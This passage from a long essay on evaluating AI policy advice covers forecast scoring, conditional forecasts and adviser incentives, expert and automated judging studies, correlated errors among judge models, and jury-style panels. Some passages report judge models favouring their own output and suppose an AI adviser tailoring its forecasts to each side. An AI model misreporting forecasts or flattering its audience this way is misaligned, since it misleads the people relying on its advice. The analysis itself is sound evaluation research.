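In an invented example, two forecasters both think there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will exist by a certain year. One thinks the panel has an 80 per cent chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 10 per cent chance of announcing it wrongly if it doesn't. Her forecast that the panel will announce AGI should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45 per cent. The other expects experts to keep raising their standards, so he puts those chances at 40 and 2 per cent, and his forecast should be 21 per cent. Their forecasts differ by 24 percentage points, even though they agree about the technology, because they disagree about how experts will judge it.

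The definition therefore measures when a majority of a particular group will agree, so the date depends on who is in the group. A panel of sceptics would reach a majority later than a panel of enthusiasts watching the same systems, and replacing a few members could move the date if opinion were evenly split. Panellists may also agree only some time after the event, since they need to see what a system can do before they vote.

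A panel vote may be the best way to resolve a forecast about a contested concept, but it only identifies the side that currently has the most support, which Gallie called the "effective champions". If a forecaster thinks AGI already exists but the panel hasn't agreed, a proper scoring rule still rewards her for predicting the panel's vote and gives her no credit for her view of AGI, even if she is right.

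If panellists also make the forecasts, they have some control over the outcome. A panellist who staked her reputation on an early date has a reason to vote that the event has happened. The organisers could limit this by having other people vote, or by collecting every panellist's vote each year and publishing the share who say "yes". Readers could then see a rise from 20 to 45 per cent, whereas under a majority rule the answer would be "no" in both years.

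The council could use the same device by asking nine local people to vote in 2030 on whether its charge has been a success. A forecast of that vote would resolve on time and receive a proper score. But if five of the nine were shopkeepers, the system could score well by forecasting the shops' takings and ignoring the traffic.

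## Evaluating policy advice

Even a good forecast of traffic, or of a panel's vote, isn't enough for the council to decide what to do. The council also asked for a recommendation, which combines forecasts with claims about the present, judgements about what matters and assumptions about what the council can carry out. An evaluator who gives the whole recommendation one grade is also deciding how much each of these counts.

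### The parts of a recommendation

Suppose the AI system's advice takes the form of a two-page memo recommending the charge over a parking levy, a yearly fee on employers for each parking space they provide (the memo and all its figures are invented). Different parts of it need different evaluators:

| Part | Content of the memo | Who or what can grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 31,000 vehicles enter the centre on an average weekday | Anyone with the traffic counter log |
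| Predicted effects | A 70 per cent chance that the charge will cut this by at least 10 per cent | A scoring rule, a year after the charge begins |
| Weighing of gains and losses | The benefits to most residents outweigh the cost to low earners | No single evaluator |
| Feasibility | The cameras can be working within nine months | Engineers, lawyers and finance officers |
| Fairness in presenting the options | A page and a half on the charge, two sentences on the parking levy | People who favour each option |

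An error in one part of the memo can cause errors in others. If the true count is 13,000 vehicles, the charge will raise less money and save less time than the memo assumes, and the case for it may fail. An error in the number of bus stops might change nothing. The council should start by checking the claims that would reverse the recommendation if they were corrected.

An evaluator can't check whether a memo weighs gains against losses correctly, but can work out how much the recommendation depends on the weights. Suppose the charge brings most residents benefits worth £4 million a year and costs low earners £1.5 million. If a pound lost by a low earner counts the same as any other pound, the charge is worth adopting. If it counts w times as much, the charge is worth adopting only if 1.5w is less than 4, so the recommendation reverses when w passes about 2.7. An economist can check that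 figure. Councillors are the ones to argue about whether the right weight is 2 or 4, and they can do so if the memo gives the reversal point.

Judging feasibility partly means making a forecast, which the council can check in nine months by seeing whether the cameras are working. But it can learn a lot before then by asking the people who would have to install them, and a lawyer can tell it whether it has the power to fine drivers from outside the city.

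To check whether the memo presents the options fairly, the council could ask supporters of the parking levy whether the memo includes their best argument. It should also look for missing options, such as more frequent buses with no charge at all, because a memo could describe the charge and the levy accurately and fairly but leave out the option most residents would have chosen.

### Forecasts for policies that nobody adopts

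The memo's 70 per cent is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action. To compare the charge with the levy, the council needs a conditional forecast for each. If it adopts only one, it will never observe what the other would have done.

This gives an adviser a reason to lie. Suppose she believes that policy A would succeed with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.05. The council will adopt whichever policy she gives the higher probability, then pay her according to her Brier score on that policy (lower is better). If she is honest, the council adopts A and her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she reports 0.04 for A and an honest 0.05 for B, the council adopts B and her expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Nobody will check her false forecast for A, because the council didn't adopt it. She has cut her expected score by four-fifths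 by steering the council towards a policy she believes will almost certainly fail, because near-certain failures are easy to predict.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that changing the scoring formula can't fully solve this. If the decision-maker always applies a fixed rule to the forecasts to choose an action, no formula can make honesty about every option the adviser's single best strategy. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that experts have no incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody tests. Two advisers who agree about A but disagree about B will expect the same payment from any report that leads the council to adopt A, so no payment can give each of them a reason to report her own belief about B.

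A council that only wants to know which policy is best can settle for less. Othman and Sandholm described a special case in which the decision-maker asks an expert for a recommendation, and Chen and colleagues worked out when payments can make the decision-maker's preferred action the expert's most profitable recommendation. In the example, the council could pay the adviser one point if the adopted policy succeeds, minus her Brier score. If she believes the probability of success is q and reports p, she expects

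q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)²

An honest forecast for A now earns her 0.36 on average, while getting B adopted would earn her at most 0.0025. She will report 0.6 for A. For B she can report any number below 0.6 without affecting her payment, so the council still can't rely on her forecast for B. This matters if B is much cheaper than A and the council would accept a somewhat lower chance of success to save money.

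Advisers who compete have a different incentive to mislead. In a decision market, forecasters bet on the outcome of each option, and the organiser cancels the bets on options that the decision-maker rejects. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can therefore distort the forecasts for rejected options at no cost to themselves. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. She steers the company towards the option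 that other traders have misjudged most, whereas the single adviser in the earlier example steered the council towards the most predictable policy.

Advisers may also care which policy wins for reasons unrelated to their score. A consultant who hopes to sell the council its cameras would gain from a high forecast for the charge. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with such interests. Chen and colleagues describe the approach as compensating the expert when the decision-maker takes an action she likes less, so that she no longer prefers one action to another. It assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome she is forecasting. The council could therefore use it for a forecast of the city's population, which informs the decision about the charge but barely depends on it, though not for a forecast of traffic under the charge.

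Even honest conditional forecasts can mislead the council about cause and effect. Suppose the council will adopt the charge if and only if a new tram line opens on time. Suppose also that, with or without the charge, traffic has a 70 per cent chance of falling if the tram opens on time and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't (invented figures). A correct forecast then gives traffic a 70 per cent chance of falling if the council adopts the charge and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, but the 50-point gap is entirely due to the tram. The council should ask what would happen if it adopted the charge regardless of whether the tram opened on time, though it can't score the answer simply by looking at cases where it adopted the charge.

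### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues address the incentive problem by giving every option some chance of adoption and dividing the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know he is more likely to mark some questions, they will neglect the others. But if he might mark any of them, and gives more weight to the ones he was less likely to pick, each student's expected mark is the same as if he had marked everything.

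For example, the council could adopt the policy with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each policy's Brier score then enters the adviser's expected total in full:

0.9 × (score on the favourite / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score on the other / 0.1)

The probabilities cancel, so she can't gain by changing which policy is the favourite. Honest forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.05 for the other policy have an expected total penalty of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. If she reports 0.04 for A, her expected penalty on A rises to 0.24 + (0.04 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.55 and her total to about 0.60, so lying now roughly doubles her penalty. Random adoption also removes the confusion with the tram, provided the lottery is independent of whether the tram opens on time.

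To keep the adviser honest, the council must sometimes adopt the worse policy. With a 10 per cent chance of adopting B, its overall chance of success falls from 60 to 54.5 per cent. It could reduce the chance of adopting B to 1 per cent, but if the lottery then picked B and B succeeded, the adviser's score would be 0.95² / 0.01 ≈ 90, compared with at most about 0.36 if the council adopted A. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that, in general, small probabilities produce highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the decision-maker.

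Governments rarely do this, for understandable reasons. A mayor would have to tell residents that a lottery had imposed a policy her own advisers expected to fail, and a court might not accept the lottery as a sufficient reason. She would also be tempted to ignore the draw, and advisers who expect her to do so will stop taking the unlikely option seriously, which defeats the purpose. Finally, the method rewards honesty on average, but most cities decide whether to introduce a congestion charge only once, so the rewards have no chance to average out.

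Randomisation is easier to defend in a trial. If the council could randomly assign some districts to the charge and others to the levy, it would observe both policies without making anyone accept a citywide policy picked by lottery. But drivers might avoid the charge by parking in a neighbouring district, so the results could be a poor guide to the effects of a citywide scheme.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes instead asking for forecasts of a proxy and then choosing the option that looks best. As the proxy, the council might use independent engineers' later estimate of what each policy would have done. It could also score forecasts for both policies with reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters against another team's answers. Either way, the adviser's score would depend on other people's opinions about the rejected policy, including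 any mistakes they share with her.

### Blind ranking by experts

Most studies of AI policy advice measure which advice experts prefer rather than its outcomes. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten research papers on social security in China. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 each wrote new recommendations based on the rest of each paper. Three specialists then ranked the two models' recommendations and the human researchers' without being told who had written them. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers and GPT-4o came last on nine, with the human researchers usually in between.

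If the three versions had been equally good, the chance of any of them coming first on nine or more papers would have been only about one in 940. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the ranking may partly reflect how Ke and colleagues prepared the texts. The researchers' recommendations were in paragraphs and the models' were in bullet points, which would have revealed who wrote them. Ke and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1, one of the competitors, condense the researchers' versions into bullet points. This meant the specialists compared DeepSeek-R1's own advice with its summaries of the researchers' advice. Other experts corrected changes of meaning in the summaries, but even an accurate summary can lose the reasoning that made a recommendation convincing.

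The study also shows that a single ranking can hide a plan's weaknesses. On social insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 beat the human researchers with a longer and more specific plan. It proposed fines of two to three times the unpaid contributions and a reduced pension contribution for riders earning less than 60 per cent of the local average wage. Such numbers make a proposal easier to act on and check, but they may still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 cited Germany's exemption for people earning less than 520 euros a month as a model for low earners, although Germany had raised that limit to 538 euros in January 2024. It also said the cost of its plan would be controllable because more people would pay in, but nobody scored that forecast.

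Ke and colleagues conclude that language models have significant limitations in balancing interests and controlling fiscal risks. A finance ministry might care most about those two tasks, yet DeepSeek-R1 still came first. Both models are well behind current ones, so the study's method is more useful than its ranking. The council could copy the blind comparison, but ask the experts to grade each part of the memo separately and have the human authors write their own bullet points.

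### Comparison with official recommendations

Expert time is expensive, so researchers have looked for reference answers that a program can use to score advice. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly 500 recommendations from 110 official and charity reports on British care homes, American foster care and serious incidents involving children. Three models received the evidence behind each recommendation and wrote their own. Word-matching formulas and judge models scored how similar these were to the originals, and subject experts rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations from 1 to 3.

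No automatic measure correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings of similarity. Two of the three judge models did worse than simpler similarity measures. Edwards and colleagues also report that the judges based on GPT-4 and Cohere's Command R+ gave higher scores to their own output, which would be a serious fault in a judge of policy advice.

The published averages are weak evidence that the judges favoured their own models. When the models worked without an example, all three judges, including one based on Llama 3, gave GPT-4o's recommendations the highest average score across the three collections. When the models received one example first, all three gave Command R+ the highest average, and the GPT judge scored it at 2.34 against 2.14 for its own model. This agreement is what one would expect if the winning model's recommendations really were closer to the originals. Judges may well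 favour their own output on other tasks, but a test for this has to separate favouritism from a real difference in quality.

A larger problem is the use of official recommendations as the reference. Edwards and colleagues note that the process of writing them can be biased and very often produces poor content. In one child protection case, the evidence was that professionals had not explored a family's relationships, and that a genogram, a kind of family tree, would have helped. The official recommendation was for a seven-minute briefing and some tips on gut feelings and professional curiosity. A model that recommended drawing genograms would have followed the evidence more closely but scored lower for likeness to the official recommendation.

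The experts' ratings support the same conclusion. Without an example, GPT-4o's recommendations scored between 2.79 and 2.86 for relevance to the evidence, but only 2.46 to 2.55 for relevance to the human recommendation. Edwards and colleagues suggest that models may be better at offering a different perspective than at reproducing the official one. The experts also judged about 60 per cent of the recommendations practical enough to implement, but this is an early opinion that nobody tested by implementing them.

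### Models and the public record

A council's view of its options also depends on how it reads the letters it receives. US federal agencies must invite public comments on most new regulations and respond to the significant comments. Some agencies now use language models to sort the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits.

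All four models correctly identified whether comments supported or opposed the rule in 91 to 96 per cent of a sample that the researchers had labelled. But when the models named the main argument in their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 1.4 per cent of comments. For example, a convenience store worker objected that the rule would force shops to stock perishable food that would spoil. GPT-5.4 called this "small store burden", Gemini 3.1 Pro called it "inventory waste", and the other two called it "small business impact".

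Some of this disagreement is just wording, since "a burden on small shops" and "an impact on small businesses" mean much the same thing. When Najera and colleagues made the models choose from 17 categories written by nutrition experts, full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent. Most comments still received at least two readings, and the models matched the researchers' choice of category only 41 to 70 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that the categories suppress disagreement instead of resolving it.

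The choice of categories could change the advice the council gets. The memo may recommend a grant if a model files a shopkeeper's letter under "business costs", but an exemption if it files the letter under "elderly customers who can't take the bus". The council could run several models and have people read the letters the models label differently. In a trial of this kind, a human reader changed their label on 21 of 40 comments after seeing the models' labels, and nine of the new labels matched none of the models' initial ones. With only one reader, the trial shows that comparing labels can prompt new interpretations, but not that they are better.

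In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US rules from 2016 to 2026. For 558 proposed rules, they asked five models how the rule should change, then had another model check whether each claim in the answer matched one made by a real commenter.

Under the plain instructions, only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims made a point that people had also made. Most of the rest made a new point about a topic that people had raised. The kinds of change the models proposed also differed from people's. About 86 per cent of GPT-5 mini's claims were requests to modify the proposal, compared with 44 per cent of people's. Sixty per cent of its claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and it hardly ever argued from experience.

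Spangher and colleagues measured how often a model and a commenter took the same side when both addressed the same point. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65 per cent of the time and with labour unions 48 per cent. GPT-5's agreement varied less, from 61 per cent with unions to 68 per cent with industry. Telling a model to write as a union representative barely changed which arguments it made. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules helped more, raising the share of matching claims from 18 to 25 per cent, so missing information may limit the models more than missing instructions. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025 and ran with little reasoning.

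Spangher and colleagues call their benchmark "descriptive rather than normative", so a model gets credit for repeating a popular falsehood but none for noticing a legal flaw that everyone missed. The people who write to an agency about a rule aren't a representative sample of those it affects. The figure of 18 to 30 per cent isn't necessarily low, because real commenters also make points that nobody else makes. To interpret it, one would need to know how often a single commenter's claims match anyone else's.

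The benchmark is still a good test of a narrower task, predicting what residents will object to, because their actual letters are the right standard for judging those predictions. But a model could match every letter and still give the council bad advice about what it should do about the charge.

### Mirrored prompts

Advice can favour one group, which is a reason to test it directly for even-handedness. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of work from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. A judge model compares the two answers on criteria such as how fully each engages with the request and how strong its arguments are. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent and Llama 4 scored 66 per cent.

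OpenAI had published a different design a month earlier. It wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model checked the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the tested model's own and covering only one side. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions and showed bias more often on emotional ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. Most answers in real use had nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is little guide to how often the political ones were biased.

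Both companies tested their own products with their own judge models. A judge that shares a model's political assumptions may not detect when an answer relies on them.

The council could run two mirrored tests on its adviser. If it asks for one speech in favour of the charge and one against, the speeches should differ in content but be equally good. If it asks for the probability that traffic will fall, first as a supporter of the charge and then as an opponent, the answer should stay the same. A system that gives the supporter 70 per cent and the opponent 45 (invented figures) is tailoring its forecast to what each side wants to hear, and at least one of its answers is wrong.

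A system can pass both tests and still be wrong. It could write two equally weak speeches, or give everyone a forecast of 70 per cent when the evidence supports 30. If nine careful studies out of ten found that charges reduce traffic, a memo that presented the question as evenly balanced would mislead the council. An even-handed account is more appropriate for the question of whether low earners should bear part of the cost, because the studies can't settle it. The evaluator therefore needs to separate the factual parts of a memo from the contested ones before deciding which parts should be balanced.

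Mirrored prompts also test only the sides that someone thought to write down. Spangher and colleagues asked models how a rule should change, without mentioning a side, and most of the models still leaned towards government or industry. When the models addressed a point that commenters had raised, they argued both sides of it 18 per cent of the time. Arguing both sides doesn't help an agency that has to choose, though a test that rewards balance might score it well.

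### Judging advice by what happened

The council can also file the memo and review it after two years, when it will know whether the cameras were working on time, how much traffic fell and what the scheme cost. None of the studies of expert ranking or likeness to human text had this information.

The usual objection is that outcomes depend on luck as well as skill. Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent (invented figures). After ten decisions each, the worse adviser has a 41 per cent chance of at least as many successes as the better one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the council would need about 385 decisions from each adviser, far more than it will make about transport in a generation.

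The objection is much weaker against a review of individual claims. One memo might contain 20 forecasts of things like the number of exemptions, the income from fines and the date the cameras start working. Checking them all gives more evidence of the adviser's skill than a single verdict on the charge, though the forecasts aren't fully independent. Even one outcome can be strong evidence against an adviser who claimed to be nearly certain. If the memo gave a 2 per cent chance of the cameras being late and another adviser gave 30 per cent, a delay is 15 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first.

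Reviewers who know how things turned out will also find it hard to judge fairly what the adviser could have known. The council can limit this bias by having one group grade the memo's reasoning without knowing the outcome, using only the evidence available when the adviser wrote the memo. Another group can score the forecasts. If the first group finds the reasoning sound but the outcome was bad, the council may just have been unlucky. If this happens repeatedly, the reviewers may share the adviser's mistakes.

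A record of outcomes is selective too, because only the advice that the council followed gets a full test. An adviser whose bold proposals always lose the vote will have a record of only safe ones. A good scheme can also fail because the council managed the camera contract badly. Before holding the adviser responsible, reviewers should therefore record whether the council did what the memo recommended.

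The remaining problem is delay. The council must vote on the charge now, and the developer may have replaced the AI system several times before the review is complete. The review would still show which kinds of claim proved unreliable, such as construction dates, and the council could check those more carefully in the next memo. It would not settle whether the council was right to accept the cost to low earners.

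## Combining many judges

The council could ask nine evaluators instead of one to judge its memo, then combine their verdicts. A panel of judges, whether people or models, can cancel out individual judges' mistakes or represent people who want different things. A council that wants fewer mistakes should drop judges who are often wrong, but one that wants to represent its residents can't drop judges for disagreeing.

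### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet made the classic case for panels in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. It assumes that each judge is more likely than not to be right (competence) and that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely (independence). Under these assumptions, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. If each judge is right, say, 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three judges and 90 per cent with nine.

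Adding judges makes the majority verdict worse when each judge is wrong more often than right. If nine independent judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 27 per cent of the time.

The theorem can help with the memo's claim that 31,000 vehicles enter the centre each weekday, because the claim is either right or wrong. It doesn't apply to whether low earners should bear part of the cost, unless that question has a correct answer that the judges are likely to find. Nine votes on it would still show what nine people want, but then it matters most which nine the council asked.

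### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same items. Suppose n judges are equally reliable and each pair has the same correlation. Averaging n independent judges would divide the variance of their error by n. With correlated judges, it divides the variance only by

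n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance as much as the panel does. For nine judges with a correlation ρ of 0.5, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. On three of the four tests, the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member, and with a simulation in which the judges made the same kinds of mistake independently:

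| Test | Effective size | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

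On the first test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped, even though the weights were calculated using the correct labels.

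Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because nine models that all adopt the same minority reading are counted as making the same mistake. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the effective size was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

Comparing a panel with the best single judge also understates the panel's value a little, since nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. On the first test, the panel's accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the nine judges' average of 67.5 per cent, which is the accuracy to expect from a judge picked at random. For a council with no answer key, a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

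*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. People also find some wrong answers more tempting than others, so random choice is a low standard. However, the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of models may therefore approve a wrong answer from the model it grades because its members would have given the same answer.

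The pattern holds for recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges.

A larger effective size doesn't always make a panel more accurate, though, because the independence that weaker judges add may not make up for their extra mistakes. On the same questions, a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective size of 3.83 but was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for those three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0.

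A panel with a small effective size can still be worth having. In a test on product descriptions, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed each of its members. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always identify it.

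If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, they cast 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent because several judges can make the same mistake on a misleading question. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant winner in up to 28 per cent of comparisons where an analysis by question did not. Evaluators should therefore report the result as coming from 100 questions.

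### Agreement among models and agreement with people

When judge models agree about the council's leaflet, they may have recognised its quality or they may share a preference that residents don't have. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested which explanation fits better. They used 1,182 answers to questions about daily life in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five models. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of each kind of pair:

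| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the last two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues call subjective, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did. But they agreed with people only 58 and 66 per cent as much as people agreed among themselves, compared with 88 per cent on the checkable criterion.

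The models may share a bias, as forecasters might if they all relied on the same study, and averaging their scores removes only their separate errors. Mukherjee and colleagues measure agreement between two sets of scores as an angle whose cosine is their correlation. At 0 degrees the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated. The researchers used the average score of two people as the reference and compared a third person and the models with it. For acceptable language, the third person was 64.4 degrees from the reference, a typical model was 75.4 and the average of five models was 67.6. They estimated that averaging even an unlimited number of such models would get no closer than 66.5 degrees.

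They conclude that no panel of these models, however large, would match one person on either subjective criterion, though the gap would be small. On acceptable language, the unlimited panel's correlation with the reference would be about 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the third person. On invented content, it would be 0.43 compared with 0.44. The stronger result is that agreement among the models, which developers usually report, did not reveal the gap. The five models include some old ones, such as GPT-4, and only one of the three criteria was checkable.

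A few trusted human ratings can show whether model judges are too lenient or too strict, which makes it possible to choose a voting rule that corrects for the bias. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes 14 judges that approved answers too readily. A majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent, because most of the judges made the same kind of mistake. Rejecting an answer when any four of the 14 objected reduced it to 2.8 per cent. With judges that were too strict, the same rule would reject too many good answers.

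Without any trusted ratings, even the ranking of two systems can be impossible to recover. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that scores with two levels are fairly safe. If a judge treats all systems alike and is more likely to say "good" when an answer really is good, the system with more "good" verdicts is better. With three or more levels, this reasoning can fail. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two systems as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), with these invented results:

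| | Poor | Adequate | Good | Average if the judge is accurate | Average if it calls a fifth of adequate answers poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| System Y | 20 | 64 | 16 | 1.96 | 2.12 |

System X is better if the judge is accurate, but system Y is better if the judge is harsh on adequate answers. The grades are the same in both cases, so they can't show which system is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't solve this problem in general if the evaluator knows only how often each judge gives each score.

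### Juries and simulated raters

When a panel is meant to represent people, someone has to decide whom. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the evaluator state this choice openly. The system learns from a set of ratings how each rater tends to judge. The evaluator then describes a jury, for instance six drivers and six bus passengers. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

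The choice of jury can determine the verdict. Suppose, as before, that 30 per cent of drivers and 80 per cent of bus passengers call the recommendation good. Expected approval is 55 per cent for a jury with six members from each group, but 42.5 per cent for one with nine drivers and three bus passengers. Gordon and colleagues' system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. In this example, expected approval falls below half once drivers hold eight of the twelve seats, so councillors could debate whether drivers should have that many.

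Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, with 18 moderators of online communities choosing the juries. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times as much representation as in the original dataset, and their juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody. The 14 per cent shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better. Because the system only predicts how jurors would vote, they can't consider new evidence or explain their votes.

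A newer approach gives a language model examples of one person's past judgements and asks it to judge as that person would. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 comparisons of chatbot answers from 32 trained raters, who could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". The raters explained their choices aloud afterwards. The best simulation, which used both a person's judgements and their explanations, predicted that person's choices more often than a model without the examples, by 9.9 percentage points for comparisons of harmlessness and 5.8 points for helpfulness. Another person's examples helped much less, so the model was learning something about the individual. Adding records of where the rater clicked and how long they spent made the predictions worse.

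These gains are modest, because the simulations didn't beat always predicting the answer that a person gave most often. The simulations were least accurate for people who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the group. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the simulation predicted the rater's answer about 36 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing among three options. A council would want simulated residents mainly to find out what minorities think, and that is where they are least reliable. The study used old models, the best of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

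### Cross-camp agreement

Another kind of panel selects answers that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. This rule replaced a simple majority vote in March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

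Raters call a note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. The system explains each rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is positive for people who are generous to every note. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean in opposite ways. The note term captures the remaining approval and determines whether X publishes the note. The system infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the values for all the terms that best reproduce them. It penalises large note terms more than large viewpoint values, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can.

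Suppose the council uses the method for notes explaining the congestion charge. Supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1, the overall mean is 0.5, and all the rater terms are 0. Note P says that the charge will make the city pleasant again, and note Q explains who is exempt. The fitted values are invented:

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0 | 0.2 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.4 | 0.1 |
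| Rating from a supporter | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Rating from an opponent | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average if nine in ten raters are supporters | 0.82 | 0.78 |

P has the higher average because most of the raters already support the charge. Q has the higher note term because some of its approval can't be explained by viewpoint. Recruiting more supporters would raise P's average without improving its note term. But the example has only one line of disagreement. If residents also disagreed about whether to trust the council, a single viewpoint number could miss that division.

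The notes that pass this test seem fairly good. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) showed people randomly chosen notes on posts. The notes selected by the algorithm did better on the study's main measures than those with the highest average ratings. On the site, people who saw a selected note were less likely to share the post. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system's use of professional fact-checking, cites emerging research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It adds that the algorithm does nothing about subjects that nobody writes notes on.

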